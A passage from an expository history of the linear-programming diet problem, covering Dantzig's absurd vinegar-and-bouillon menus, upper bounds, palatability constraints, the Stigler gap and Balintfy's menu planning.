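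The fourth menu was almost the same as the third, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses, the dark syrup left over from refining sugar, had replaced the bran. Dantzig supposed that the two were nutritionally similar. Capping bran had not changed whatever had favored it in the model, so the solution moved to a near substitute, and capping molasses would have moved it to a third food.

At this point Anne got tired of the game. She had studied the menus and found some good ideas in them. She told Dantzig she was putting him on her diet, and he lost 22 pounds.

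The weight loss is not evidence of how well the program worked, because neither of them ever followed one of its menus in full. Its only demonstrated use was to give suggestions to someone who already knew how to plan a meal. Conversable Economist similarly argues that such calculations are useful because they can bring up alternatives that nobody would otherwise have considered.

### Dry weight per calorie

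Suppose first that calories are the only limit. The best diet then gets all 1,500 calories from the food with the most dry weight per calorie. If that food is banned or capped, the remaining calories come from the next food in the ranking.

The ranking has a simple structure. USDA's *Food Composition Classics* mentions the general factors 4-9-4, which are the calories in a gram of protein, fat and carbohydrate respectively. Let P, F and C be the grams of each in a food and A the grams of ash, meaning the minerals, including salt. Then

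dry weight per calorie = (P + F + C + A) ÷ (4P + 9F + 4C).

A food with no fat or ash scores exactly ¼, regardless of its water content or its mix of protein and carbohydrate, so sugar ties with lean, unsalted protein. Fat lowers the score, to 1/9 for pure lard. By this formula only ash can raise a food above ¼. In a real table, a food can also score above ¼ if the table lists fibre, which people digest poorly, at fewer than 4 calories per gram, or if the table contains a mistake. Dantzig's objective therefore hardly distinguished among ordinary low-fat foods, and the foods that stood out were salty, fibrous or wrongly recorded.

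The following ranking is calculated from figures that are not Dantzig's. The figures for peas and parsnips come from Chest of Books, with those for parsnips converted to cover only the edible part. The others are round values typical of such foods.

| Food | Dry weight in 100 g | Calories in 100 g | Dry grams per calorie | Amount with 1,500 calories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar, water recorded as zero | 100 g | 20 | 5.00 | 7.5 litres |
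| Bouillon cubes of 4 g | 95 g | 175 | 0.54 | 214 cubes |
| Wheat bran | 90 g | 215 | 0.42 | 1.5 lb |
| Blackstrap molasses | 75 g | 230 | 0.33 | 1.4 lb |
| Parsnips | 17 g | 66 | 0.26 | 5 lb |
| Dried peas | 90.5 g | 365 | 0.25 | 0.9 lb |
| Vinegar, water recorded correctly | 5 g | 20 | 0.25 | 7.5 litres |
| Lard | 100 g | 900 | 0.11 | 0.4 lb |

The top four foods are in the same order as in Dantzig's story. The figure for bran assumes that its fibre provides little energy. If Dantzig's data had been based on 4 calories per gram of carbohydrate in bran, including fibre, bran would have scored about 0.25 and would not have stood out.

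We repeat the four runs with only the calorie limit and Dantzig's changes. We treat the limit of "a couple of cupfuls" of bran as 120 grams. The last two columns show the amounts Dantzig reported and the calories they would contain at the values above.

| Run | Change before the run | Best diet with only a calorie limit | Amount Dantzig reported | Calories in that amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 7.5 litres (2 gallons) of vinegar | 500 gallons | 380,000 |
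| 2 | No vinegar | 214 bouillon cubes | 200 cubes | 1,400 |
| 3 | At most 3 cubes | 1.5 lb of bran and 3 cubes | 2 lb of bran | 1,950 |
| 4 | At most 120 g of bran | 1.2 lb of molasses, 120 g of bran and 3 cubes | 2 lb of molasses | 2,090 |

The total score falls from 7,500 grams of supposed dry weight in the first run to about 810 in the second, 630 in the third and 520 in the fourth. A diet of only peas would score about 370. Most of the apparent gain came from the vinegar error, and each later change lowered the score by less than the one before. The shadow price of the calorie limit also falls, from 5 grams per additional permitted calorie in the first run to a third of a gram in the fourth.

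A few more caps would have removed the foods with unusual scores and left a long list of foods close to ¼. The menus might still not have been sensible. A linear program can give the whole allowance to a food that is only slightly better than the others, so it could have prescribed five pounds of parsnips a day.

Dantzig's full model also had nutrient requirements, which explain why each menu contained a more or less conceivable meal alongside the absurd item. Some calories had to go to foods that supplied vitamins and minerals, and the rest could go to whatever scored best. Binding requirements also affect the ranking of foods, because a food that helps to meet one is worth more than its dry weight, by an amount that depends on the requirement's shadow price.

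Dry weight per calorie probably doesn't explain the molasses by itself. Raw spinach, with roughly 9 grams of dry matter and 23 calories in 100 grams, scores about 0.37 on that measure, which is higher than molasses. If Dantzig's list gave spinach similar values, something else must have favoured molasses. His own explanation, that molasses has nutrients similar to those in bran, would account for this. Once bran was capped, the diet would have lacked something bran had supplied, and molasses, which is rich in minerals, could have provided it.

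### Which quantities are possible?

Five hundred gallons of vinegar is about 1,890 litres and weighs nearly two tonnes. It would fit within the calorie limit only if a litre had less than 0.8 calories. At the round value used above, a litre has 200 calories, so the limit would have restricted the diet to about two gallons of vinegar, even with the vinegar's water content recorded as zero.

If the data source also gave no calories for vinegar and the card had a zero, the program would have been unbounded, and no finite amount of vinegar would have been optimal. To get exactly 500 gallons, the program would have needed either a tiny and improbable calorie value or some other limit that Dantzig did not mention. More likely, he exaggerated or misremembered.

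The 200 bouillon cubes are much easier to accept. At 7 calories each they contain 1,400 calories, which leaves only 100 for the rest of the menu, but a slightly lower value per cube would make room. In Smith's later model, meeting the nutrient requirements took 349 calories. If Dantzig's other foods had also contained 349 calories, 200 cubes would have fitted at just under 6 calories each. The comparison is rough, because Dantzig and Smith may have used different requirements and the cubes contain some protein.

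Two pounds of bran or molasses seems too much for Dantzig's calorie limit. Even with nothing else on the menu, either food could contain no more than about 1.65 calories per gram. Bran might have met this if his table listed it as very low in calories. Molasses is harder to explain, because at 4 calories per gram of sugar it would have to be no more than about two-fifths sugar, which is low even for blackstrap. A pound to a pound and a half would fit, so Dantzig may have been rounding up, or his limit may have been looser than he remembered.

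### The doctor's reply

Dantzig's doctor saw no need for a salt limit in the nutritional requirements, since most people had enough sense not to take too much. This was a reasonable assumption about people. Someone can go short of a vitamin for months without noticing, so a written minimum is useful, but they can taste too much salt at the first mouthful. At breakfast, for example, Dantzig couldn't swallow four bouillon cubes, which were 2 per cent of the daily amount in his computed diet.

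The requirements were thus adequate for their intended readers, whose sense of taste kept them from eating too much salt, so the list needed no numerical limit. Dantzig used the same list in a calculation that had no limit on salt, and he had promised to eat the diet it produced. At roughly 2.4 grams of salt per bouillon cube, that diet would have contained about a pound of salt a day, which would have killed him.

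Asking the doctor for maximums before running the program would have worked for salt, since the doctor evidently knew that too much was dangerous and could have suggested a figure. But Dantzig would hardly have thought to ask how much vinegar a person may safely drink in a day. If he had asked for an upper limit on each of 500 foods, the doctor would have had to make most of them up.

Running the model and reading the menu was an easier way to find missing limits. It revealed them one at a time, starting with those whose absence raised the score most, and took only a telephone call before supper. But it finds only faults that a reader can see in a list of foods. Anne could tell that two pounds of bran was too much, but she couldn't have seen that a menu lacked a vitamin missing from the model's requirements, as Stigler's diet lacked a proper source of B12.

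Fulkerson's objection is relevant here too. A planner who makes schedules for others may never find out which conditions he has left out, or may find out only when they complain, whereas Dantzig was planning his own meals and found out at breakfast. *Optimized Diet* comments that few people are willing or able to state exactly what they expect from their own diet, and that stating requirements for someone else's is apparently much easier. It may only seem easier because the person writing the requirements does not have to eat the result.

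The repairs brought back the kind of rule that Dantzig had been proud of removing from planning. In an interview that Lustig published as *Profile of George Dantzig*, he said that wartime planners had no way to compute the best plan and so relied on "ground rules". A typical rule was to ask General Arnold, the head of the army air forces, which alternative he preferred, and a big plan might have hundreds of such rules. Dantzig counted replacing them with a single objective function among his most important contributions. His diet began with only an objective function, but by the fourth run it also had a ban on vinegar, a limit on bouillon and a limit on bran, which Anne had set. These were far fewer than hundreds of rules, and the objective still determined the rest of the menu. But he stopped after four runs without an acceptable diet, so we don't know how many more rules he would have needed.

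### How far to trust the story

Dantzig's account is a humorous memoir, published more than thirty-five years after the event. It contains no computer output, and its dialogue is too neat to be a verbatim record. *Optimized Diet* tells a shorter version and adds drily that the story's truth "is not entirely out of the question".

Dantzig told the story again, with different details, when Lustig interviewed him at his home in Stanford. Lustig dates the conversation to 5 March 2001 in *George Dantzig Interview*.

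| | Dantzig's article, 1990 | Interview, 2001 | *Optimized Diet* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinegar in the first diet | 500 gallons | "A couple of gallons" | Several litres |
| Bouillon cubes in the second diet | 200 | 200 | About 200 |
| Cubes he tried in a cup of water | 4 | 5 | Not mentioned |
| Upper bound on cubes | 3 a day | 2 a day | Not mentioned |
| Anne's joke about the hospital | About bran | About bouillon | Not mentioned |
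| Bran and molasses | 2 lb of each | Only in a friend's cartoon | Not mentioned |

The wording of the interview may not be exactly Dantzig's. According to INFORMS's *The History of the Optimization Pioneer Interviews* (2013), contractors for the software company ILOG transcribed the videos and wrote full-text summaries, and the company selected the best parts. Still, "a couple of gallons" is more plausible than the famous 500, which is inconsistent with Dantzig's own diagnosis of the error. If only the water content was wrong, 1,500 calories would allow almost exactly two gallons of vinegar, which also fits "several litres".

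The friend was Andrew Vazsonyi, who wrote and illustrated a sketch about how Anne had upstaged her husband. His cartoon shows vinegar, molasses, bran and bouillon, so all four foods appear outside Dantzig's article. But the sketch is weak support for Dantzig's account, because Dantzig told Lustig that Vazsonyi's story did not match his own recollection, and Vazsonyi presumably heard it from the Dantzigs.

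An earlier interview supports other parts of the 1990 article. The article opens with the statistical job that Dantzig got in 1937 because Milton Friedman had left it, and with his friendship there with Duane Evans. Dantzig had said the same things six years before the article appeared, in *An Interview with George B. Dantzig* (Albers and Reid, 1986). He also told the interviewers that he had once solved two famous unsolved problems in statistics because he took them for homework. A minister he met on an aeroplane put that story in a book, and Dantzig called the printed version "a bit garbled and exaggerated but essentially correct", which may also be true of the diet story.

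The ranking by dry weight per calorie gives some independent support for the order of the foods in Dantzig's story, though not for the 500 gallons of vinegar. With ordinary composition values, vinegar comes first if its water content is taken as zero, followed by bouillon, bran and molasses. Someone inventing a funny diet could easily have thought of these foods, but would have been lucky to put them in the right order. The evidence is limited because the table includes only a few foods besides these four, and spinach already disturbs the order.

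Conversable Economist repeats the 1990 version at length without questioning the quantities. This does little harm to the general lesson about missing conditions, since two gallons of vinegar a day is also absurd. But the larger figure misrepresents what the error did. Recording the water content as zero could make vinegar the best food on the list, but with the calorie limit in force it could not produce a diet of 380,000 calories.

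### The origin of upper bounds

Dantzig wrote that his limit on bouillon cubes was "how upper bounds on variables in linear programming first began". This is hard to take literally, because linear programs had included linear inequalities since 1947, and anyone could already have used one to limit a single item.

He may have meant that the diet prompted him to look for an efficient way of handling such limits, which was a real problem at the time. The simplex method's work usually depends much more on the number of constraints than on the number of variables, and in the standard treatment each upper bound adds a constraint. The 701 program could handle 101 constraints, so Dantzig could have added three or four upper bounds but not one for each of his 500 foods.

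Dantzig and Johnson (1957) give a transportation problem as an example in *Upper Bounded Variables in Linear Programming*. A plan for shipping goods from n origins to m destinations has m + n constraints, and a capacity limit on every route adds m × n more. With 10 factories and 20 cities, the total rises from 30 constraints to 230.

Their method avoids the extra constraints. Dantzig and Johnson observed that the quantities the ordinary simplex method holds at zero could be held at any other fixed value, including an upper bound. If raising a quantity improves the objective, the method raises it until it reaches its upper bound or another quantity reaches either zero or its own upper bound. If the raised quantity reaches its bound first, the method holds it there and looks for the next improvement.

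Dantzig's diet with only a calorie limit is easy to solve this way by hand. Bouillon has the best score, so its amount increases to its cap of three cubes, which use 21 calories. Bran is next, and 120 grams of it use another 258. The remaining 1,221 calories go to molasses, which has no cap. There is still only one constraint to solve, however many of the 500 foods have caps.

The dates make it unlikely that bouillon inspired the method for bounded variables. Abraham Charnes and Carlton Lemke, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, issued a report on the computational theory of the "bounded variables problem" in 1954. Dantzig (1955) published his own short cuts that April in *Upper Bounds, Secondary Constraints, and Block Triangularity in Linear Programming*, and he must have written the paper some months earlier. RAND's program for the 701 dates from about 1954, so the diet could have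 prompted Dantzig's paper only if he ran it soon after the program began to work. Charnes and Lemke were at a different institution and had no evident reason to consider the bouillon in his diet.

In 1957, Dantzig and Johnson described upper bounds as already quite common. Their examples were factory production rates and traffic links, not diets. RAND's codes were slow to adopt the short cut of handling bounds implicitly. According to Bixby, the 1955–56 program for the IBM 704 still treated each upper bound as an explicit constraint, and he lists implicit handling among the advances of the 1970s. When Dantzig limited himself to three bouillon cubes, he probably added an ordinary constraint. He may sincerely have remembered this as the moment he first saw the need for upper bounds, but the evidence does not show that their use began there.

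Dantzig and Johnson explained that caps bring more activities into a solution because "the favored activities are not allowed to carry the whole load". Bran and molasses entered Dantzig's diet this way. In a factory, this effect is usually welcome. A machine's cap is the number of parts it can make in a day, so moving the remaining work to the next-best machine is the right response. Dantzig's cap of three bouillon cubes was only what he thought he could tolerate, and the food that replaced the excess bouillon was no better as a diet.

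Their paper also includes a method that would have suited bran better than a single cap. It handles costs that rise more and more steeply with quantity by splitting the quantity into blocks, each with its own upper bound and rate. The same method works for a benefit that tapers off. Suppose that each gram of bran scores 0.9 for fullness in the first 100 grams, 0.6 in the second 100 and 0.3 in the third. The three blocks then score 0.42, 0.28 and 0.14 per calorie. If peas score 0.25 per calorie, the solution uses 200 grams of bran before adding peas, without any fixed limit on bran. Dantzig would still have had to decide how quickly bran stops being filling, because his food tables had no figures for that.

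## Adding palatability constraints, 1955 to 1980

Palatability constraints are rules added to a diet model so that the computed diet resembles food people would eat. One might cap cabbage at four pounds a month or require two servings of meat a day. Dantzig added such rules one at a time, each after his model produced a menu he could not eat. In the following decades, other researchers wrote them in advance, sometimes dozens of them, and calculated how much they added to the cost of the diet.

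### Haddock and forty lettuce leaves

The broth and pecans introduced Paul Smith's 1961 model. The full version minimized calories subject to daily minimums for protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins. Smith started with almost 400 foods and cut the list to about 30. He removed foods that had fewer nutrients and more calories than another food, foods that were out of season for part of the year, and foods that a neighbourhood supermarket would not have, such as Japanese persimmons. He also removed foods he considered unpalatable, including watercress and barley, but kept brewer's yeast. He admitted in a footnote that judging palatability involved "certain value judgments".

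The optimal diet was 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops and a little under half a cup of wheat germ a day. It contained 349 calories, far too few to live on for long. The model had no minimum for calories. Adding one would have prevented starvation but would not have helped to choose a menu. If the minimum had been 900, every diet that met the other requirements with exactly 900 calories would have been equally optimal.

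Smith's second-best diet had cabbage in place of the wheat germ, fewer turnip tops and 66 lettuce leaves. It contains only 0.22 calories more than the best one, so the objective makes the two practically equal, though a person facing the extra 26 lettuce leaves might disagree. (By Smith's printed totals, the best diet meets only the requirements for vitamin B1 and calcium exactly, and has a twentieth of a gram too much protein. A vertex with four foods would meet at least four requirements exactly, so some of his figures are probably wrong.)

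Smith offered two ways to make the diet more varied. One was to solve the model first and then add anything up to 900 calories, the amount in the commercial slimming drinks of the time. That leaves room for almost three-quarters of a pound of lean beef. The other was to require small amounts of chosen foods in the model itself. If lⱼ is the required minimum of food j, write xⱼ = lⱼ + yⱼ, and the constraint for nutrient i becomes

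aᵢ₁y₁ + … + aᵢₙyₙ ≥ bᵢ − (aᵢ₁l₁ + … + aᵢₙlₙ).

The required foods do not make the problem larger, because they only reduce the amount of each nutrient that the rest of the diet must supply.

If someone on the diet of broth and pecans wants an egg, with 80 calories and 6 grams of protein, adding it to the finished diet raises the total from 2,590 calories to 2,670. If he instead adds the egg to the model as a constraint and solves again, it replaces a cup and a half of broth, and the total is only 2,625. The egg therefore adds a net 35 calories, its own 80 minus the 45 that its protein is worth at the shadow price. The total still rises, as Smith warned it would. A constraint can only remove diets from the feasible set, so it can't lower the minimum.

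### Sixteen nutrients, seven foods

Listing more nutrients might make rules about taste unnecessary, if only something like an ordinary diet could supply them all. Bassi (1976), in a paper also called *The Diet Problem Revisited*, calculated the cheapest diets from 117 foods at July 1975 prices in Illinois. One calculation included only Stigler's nine nutrients, at 1975 allowances, and another included sixteen.

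| | Nine nutrients | Sixteen nutrients |
|---|---|---|
| Foods | Beef kidneys, dried skimmed milk, cabbage, soybeans, canned spinach, white flour | Beef kidneys, dried skimmed milk, cabbage, red beans, raw spinach, white flour, whole wheat flour |
| Number of foods | 6 | 7 |
| Cost for a year | $139.14 | $159.58 |

Requiring seven more nutrients raised the cost by $20.44 and added one food to the list. Sixteen requirements would allow a diet of sixteen foods, but only seven were binding: calories, calcium, zinc, folacin and vitamins A, B2 and C. The diet supplied the other nine nutrients in excess, including three times the required vitamin B12.

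The longer list of nutrients made the diet safer, since Stigler's model had not guaranteed any B12. But it did little to improve the menu, in which flour made up 21 of the 32 ounces of food a day.

### Victor Smith's models

Victor Smith, an economist at Michigan State University, started from what American families bought. He used the phrase "palatable human diets" in the title of a 1959 article and presented a series of models in *Electronic Computation of Human Diets* (1964). Locks (1980) summarized the series in *The "Stigler Gap"*. Smith designed all the models to plan food for a family of three in Lansing, Michigan, at May 1955 prices.

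| Model | Main conditions | Foods | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Midget" | Minimums for 11 nutrients, and a lower and upper limit on calories | 6 | 33.6 cents |
| "Midget" with cooking aids | Adds baking powder, baking soda, flavouring extracts, vinegar and mustard | Not given | Not given |
| "Small" | Adds foods served together, such as bread and butter, with fixed amounts of some foods and caps on others | Not given | Not given |
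| "Large" | Sets minimum quantities of 41 common foods | 62 | 52.3 cents |

The six foods in the smallest model were fresh milk, margarine, carrots, potatoes, ham and enriched flour. The next model included vinegar, as Dantzig's had, but as a seasoning.

For the large model, Smith required the diet to include every food that at least 90 per cent of families in an expenditure survey had consumed. These 41 foods made up about two-thirds of the 62 in the solution. Locks could not tell exactly what the diet contained, because the book's tables were in a separate 105-page *Supplement to Electronic Computation of Human Diets* (1964).

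A survey is better evidence of what people will eat than one economist's opinion. But Smith's model required the family to eat all 41 foods, including those that 10 per cent of families did without. If 90 per cent of families used each food and chose it independently of the others, only about one in 75 would use all 41. Real choices are not independent, so the true share was probably higher, but the model still required a wider range of common foods than many of the surveyed families used.

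### The Stigler gap

In the same book, Victor Smith coined the term "Stigler gap" and gave it two meanings. For a whole diet, it is the extra cost of satisfying taste and custom as well as nutrition. This definition turned Stigler's division between physical and cultural costs into a quantity a computer could calculate. In Smith's models, the gap is 18.7 cents per person per day, or 36 per cent of the cost of the large diet.

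For a single food, the gap is its price minus the value of its nutrients at the model's shadow prices, like the 35 calories for the egg. Florencio calculated many of these gaps in *The Efficiency of Food Expenditure Among Certain Working-Class Families in Colombia* (1967), a thesis written with Smith's guidance. In Bogotá a kilogram of cheese cost 6.56 pesos and contained nutrients worth 3.95, a gap of 2.61 pesos. If a family insists on a kilogram of cheese, its cheapest diet costs 2.61 pesos more. The price of cheese would have to fall by the same amount before the model included it without that requirement.

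Florencio measured the gap for whole diets without using palatability constraints. She took records of what 40 families had eaten in 1960 and calculated the cheapest way to obtain the same nutrients. That would have cost, on average, 59 per cent of what a family had spent on food. The other 41 per cent paid for everything else that food provides. The share spent on nutrients ranged from 37 to 77 per cent across families. No family met the minimum standard for every nutrient, although 32 had spent enough to do so.

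Families must have spent some of the 41 per cent on convenience, or on foods they wrongly believed to be nourishing, rather than on pleasure. Meat accounted for 30.5 per cent of actual food costs but 0.15 per cent of costs in the computed diet, while milk's share rose from under 4 per cent to 33 per cent. Florencio pointed out that milk, combined with the right foods, was a cheaper source of protein than most people thought.

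Two families had a negative gap because their "least-cost" diets cost more than they had spent. They had eaten beef liver, which is very rich in vitamin A. Florencio had limited the model to commonly eaten foods as an indirect allowance for taste. Liver wasn't among them, so the computed diets had to match the vitamin A from more expensive sources. Her list of permitted foods acted as a palatability constraint, but it excluded a food these two families were willing to eat.

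### Foytik's 35 requirements

Modellers without a survey had to write their own rules. Chamberlin (1971), in *A Linear Programming Analysis of Human Diets Based Upon Major Staple Crops*, began with few rules and added more when the answers looked wrong, much as Dantzig had done. One solution for a rice diet contained no rice, and another solution consisted mainly of melon seeds. Chamberlin set upper or lower limits on those foods and reran the model.

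He also limited the cooked volume of children's diets, since a small child can eat only so much gruel. His first limits were 800 millilitres a day for a 10-kilogram child and 1,000 for a 20-kilogram child. He could meet them with the foods of northern Nigeria but not with those of the other four regions he studied, so he raised them to 900 and 1,250, near the top of the range observed in children.

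Foytik wrote his rules in advance. He planned a month's food for two couples in California at 1972 and 1973 prices. Professor Elder was retiring on a modest pension, and his replacement, Mr Younger, had a pregnant wife and an unfinished dissertation. The couples agreed to keep a separate allowance for guests, who might expect more lavish meals.

Foytik combined some ingredients into nine recipes for doughs and pasta dishes, because otherwise the program's solution might include flour, yeast and baking powder in proportions that no cook could use. By his figures, a 56-cent can of baking powder contains about 54 grams of calcium, and the Elders needed 48 grams a month. The same amount of calcium from dried milk would cost $6.55. If baking powder had been listed as a separate food, the solution could well have included most of a can. Balintfy, who planned institutional menus by computer, similarly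 complained that earlier diet models had left out cooking.

Foytik set 35 palatability requirements in addition to nine nutrient requirements. Most limited the amount of a cheap food, while others set a minimum for a more expensive food or required an exact amount, such as one bottle of catsup. The following table lists some of the requirements for a couple for one month, with amounts calculated from his shopping lists and recipes.

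| Requirement | Limit | Elders | Youngers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages of dough or other breadstuffs | At most 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Noodle casseroles | At most 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Bananas | At most 12 lb | 12 lb | 12 lb |
| Cabbage | At most 4 lb | 4 lb | 0.3 lb |
| Onions | At most 5 lb | 5 lb | None |
| Meat | At least 8 lb | 8 lb | 8 lb |
| Fruit, as fresh | At least 30 lb | 30 lb | 30 lb |
| Vegetables | At least 14 lb | 14 lb | 14 lb |

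Both diets contain exactly the minimum required from every expensive group and the maximum allowed of bread, noodles and bananas. Foytik noted that changing these limits would directly change the cost. Within a group, the choice of foods is as abrupt as in a model without such rules. The Elders' vegetables are onions, carrots, cabbage and tomato juice. With the same prices and available foods, the Youngers get canned peas, canned spinach and a third of a pound of cabbage, because Mrs Younger's pregnancy and the couple's age give them different nutrient requirements.

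The Elders' food cost $28.60 a month and the Youngers' $34.20. Without the palatability requirements, the costs fell to $15.20 and $18.30. The government's "low-cost" plan for similar couples cost $77.40 and $102.80, so Foytik's palatable diets cost about a third as much. He attributed a small part of the difference to prices and nearly all the rest to culture. The official plan had three times as much meat, 75 per cent more eggs and 40 per cent less flour and baked goods.

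Foytik did not claim that his requirements were the best and admitted that another researcher would probably choose different ones. The Elders' Stigler gap depends heavily on that choice. Measured from the same nutrition-only diet, it is $13.40 a month with his requirements and $62.20 with the government dietitians' official plan.

### Locks's two models

Locks, a professor of management science at Oklahoma State University, measured the gap for one man aged 23 to 50 who bought his food in the supermarkets of Stillwater, Oklahoma, in January 1976. He used 392 foods, after removing those that were obviously too expensive, such as caviar. He set lower limits on eleven nutrients and upper limits on all of them except niacin, partly to prevent toxic amounts. The eleven did not include salt, although bouillon had put too much salt in Dantzig's diet a quarter of a century earlier.

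Locks counted food in whole servings over 30 days. In his first model, which he called a subsistence diet, no food could exceed 90 servings, or one at every meal. The resulting diet had 20 foods and cost $15.55 a month, about 52 cents a day. It included 90 servings each of almonds, margarine, brown sugar and white sugar, and 88 or 89 each of hominy grits (coarse maize meal), chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers. It also included 65 servings of pinto beans, one coconut cookie and one lemon snap.

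Locks attributed the sugar to the shortage of calories in minimum-cost diets, but this does not explain why there were two kinds. Brown sugar was cheaper by weight, at 1 cent for 14 grams compared with 0.8 cents for 8 grams of white. Once brown sugar reached its cap, white sugar served as a near-identical substitute, just as molasses had replaced bran in Dantzig's diet. The few cookies probably come from the restriction to whole servings, which leaves small shortfalls that a cheap item can fill.

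Locks thought Victor Smith's smallest diet was probably better than this one, even though it had six foods rather than twenty, because it included fresh milk, potatoes and carrots.

The second model replaced the uniform cap of 90 with a different cap for each food. Dietitians assign a food a separation rating, the minimum number of meals between two servings of it. If the rating is s, Locks allowed at most 90 ÷ (s + 1) servings a month. A food with a rating of 8 can appear in one meal out of nine, or ten times. He also added 12 conditions:

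- At least 60 servings of milk, 60 of meat, poultry or fish, 90 of vegetables, 120 of bread and cereal products, and 30 of fresh fruit or juice.
- At most 30 servings of breakfast cereal, 4 candy bars, 90 servings of butter or margarine, 10 of desserts without fruit, and 4 of fish.
- One serving of milk with each serving of breakfast cereal, and one of tartar sauce with each serving of fish.

Two nutrition consultants thought this diet relatively good. It had 68 foods and cost $34.51 a month, or $1.15 a day. The Stigler gap was therefore 63 cents a day, more than the cost of the subsistence diet.

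Neither diet is certain to be the cheapest possible in whole servings. The program searched by solving one linear program after another, each with further restrictions on the quantities, and Locks stopped it after about 75,000 linear programs and eight hours of computer time. But without the restriction to whole servings, the minimum costs were $15.45 and $34.50, so the error in the gap is at most about a third of a cent a day.

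### Catsup as a vegetable

The second model sets minimums for groups of foods, and its solution meets several of them in ways Locks can hardly have wanted. His table of results lists ten servings of catsup and four of mustard among the vegetables. Without them, the diet falls short of 90 servings of vegetables, even if one counts the pickles, peas and potato chips. A 17-gram serving of catsup cost 1.3 cents and apparently counted for as much as 100 grams of cabbage, which cost 3.7 cents.

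The bread requirement has a similar weakness. The cereal products include eighteen servings of cookies. With the cookies but without the breakfast cereal, bread and cereal products total exactly 120.

The diet also had exactly the minimum 30 servings of fruit and juice, including eight servings of bananas that Locks's table lists under snacks. Locks nevertheless wrote that the diet had no fresh fruit because canned juice was cheaper. The tartar sauce rule never applied because the diet contained no fish.

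The calculation was correct. Locks wanted vegetables, but his constraint required 90 servings from a list that included catsup. He remarked that linear programming can't reach an unacceptable conclusion unless the model or its data contains an error. That is true only if classing catsup as a vegetable counts as an error in the model.

Converting the separation ratings into caps also removed the required spacing between servings. A rating of 8 is supposed to keep two servings of a food three days apart, but a cap of ten servings a month would allow all ten in four days. The model determines only how much of each food to buy, so someone still has to arrange the meals.

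### Why most foods were at their caps

In the second diet, 56 of the 68 foods were at their upper bounds. To see why, let πᵢ be the shadow price of nutrient i and write

dⱼ = cⱼ − (π₁a₁ⱼ + π₂a₂ⱼ + … + πₘaₘⱼ).

This is Victor Smith's gap for a single food, the price of food j minus the value of its nutrients. Conditions such as the minimum for vegetables also have shadow prices and enter the sum the same way nutrients do.

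If dⱼ is positive, the food costs more than it contributes, and the best quantity is zero, or the required minimum if there is one. If dⱼ is negative, each additional serving lowers the total cost, and the best quantity is the cap. Only foods with dⱼ equal to zero can have quantities in between. At a vertex there are at most as many of these in-between foods as there are nutrients and other conditions, which in Locks's second model is 11 + 12 = 23. Without the individual caps, the diet could have had only about 23 foods, even with 392 to choose from. (The restriction to whole servings can add a few.)

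Each cap moves the optimum to a new edge of the feasible set and brings in a substitute, as the caps in Dantzig's diet did, until the diet contains many foods. Locks's diet, for example, has six servings each of mayonnaise, Italian dressing and Thousand Island dressing, which is probably the cap, and one serving of French dressing.

The variety in the diet comes entirely from the caps. The objective is still cost alone, so another kind of dressing counts as a loss or, at best, as no gain. Locks's model cannot represent a man who enjoys variety and might, depending on the price, pay a few cents more for a fourth dressing but not for a fifth. It forbids a seventh serving of mayonnaise whatever the alternative costs, and includes no value for having a choice among the first six.

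The long computer search had failed to finish partly because many diets cost almost the same as the best one. Locks concluded from this that a dietitian could change the menu to suit local tastes at little extra cost, as long as someone could say what those tastes were.

### Whose taste?

The measured gaps differ a good deal.

| Model | Nutrition only | With palatability | Share of cost due to palatability |
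|---|---|---|---|
| Victor Smith, 1955 prices | 33.6 cents per person per day | 52.3 cents | 36% |
| Foytik, the Elders | $15.20 per couple per month | $28.60 | 47% |
| Foytik, the Youngers | $18.30 per couple per month | $34.20 | 46% |
| Locks, 1976 prices | 52 cents a day | $1.15 | 55% |

These four percentages measure different things, because the prices, the people and above all the rules were different. Locks's figure is also slightly too low for a comparison with pure nutrition, because his subsistence diet already limited each food to one serving per meal, which can only have raised its cost. He doubted that his result would generalize and wondered whether the gap was a useful concept at all. Later researchers still found the comparison useful. Henson (1991), for instance, estimated how dietary guidelines would affect the costs of nutrition-only and palatable diets.

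One objection is that the gap measures the modeller's taste. A programmer who caps bananas at 12 pounds does what Stigler had criticized the dietitians for doing. Foytik called his own standard arbitrary, and Locks said much the same of his serving sizes and separation ratings. If an official used such a model to set a relief payment, a family's income would depend on the modeller's food preferences.

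The modellers could reply that leaving out palatability rules is also a choice. A model with only nutrient requirements gives variety no value and allows for a man eating over a pound of dried beans a day, though almost nobody believes that variety is worthless or that a man would eat that many beans. Taste also affects the calculation even without the rules, because someone has to decide which foods to list. Paul Smith, for example, used no palatability constraints but had already removed barley from his list.

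This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify any particular set of rules. Even the aim of variety is open to question. Florencio pointed out that nobody had a quantitative measure of monotony, and suggested that some societies may prefer sameness to variety. A separation rating that kept two servings of rice three days apart would make the diet unacceptable to someone who expects rice at every meal.

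Basing the rules on surveys, as Victor Smith did, removes much of the modeller's discretion, but it makes past habits compulsory, including expensive or unhealthy ones. It can also base the cost of a poor family's diet on what richer families buy. Foytik asked for something easier, that anyone who estimates the cost of a diet state the standard of palatability and show roughly how it changes the foods and the total cost. Much of this takes little extra work with linear programming, because the solution includes a shadow price for every rule. A reader who doubts the cap on bananas, for example, can see how much it adds to the cost.

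## Changing the objective: food preferences and closeness to usual diets

Palatability constraints leave cost as the objective, but other researchers changed the objective. Some maximized how much people like their food, and others minimized the difference between the computed diet and what people already ate. Both came after a change in what the computer chose from.

### Dishes instead of ingredients

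In the early 1960s Joseph Balintfy, of Tulane University in New Orleans, began planning hospital menus by computer. His program selected dishes, such as beef stew, rather than the separate ingredients used in Stigler's and Dantzig's models. Balintfy calculated the cost and nutrients of each portion from its recipe, and assumed that any dish with an accepted recipe was palatable. Vinegar could therefore enter a menu only in the amount a recipe called for.

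Balintfy also built the structure of a meal into the model. Let xⱼₖ equal 1 if dish j is served as course k and 0 if it isn't. For every course k, the program requires

x₁ₖ + x₂ₖ + … = 1,

and it minimizes the day's cost subject to the usual minimum for each nutrient. His experimental menus had 15 courses a day, not counting bread and drinks, so they had 15 dishes however few nutrients the model listed. To prevent repetition, he surveyed people on how often they would want each dish. Once a dish had appeared on a menu, the program barred it for the corresponding number of days.

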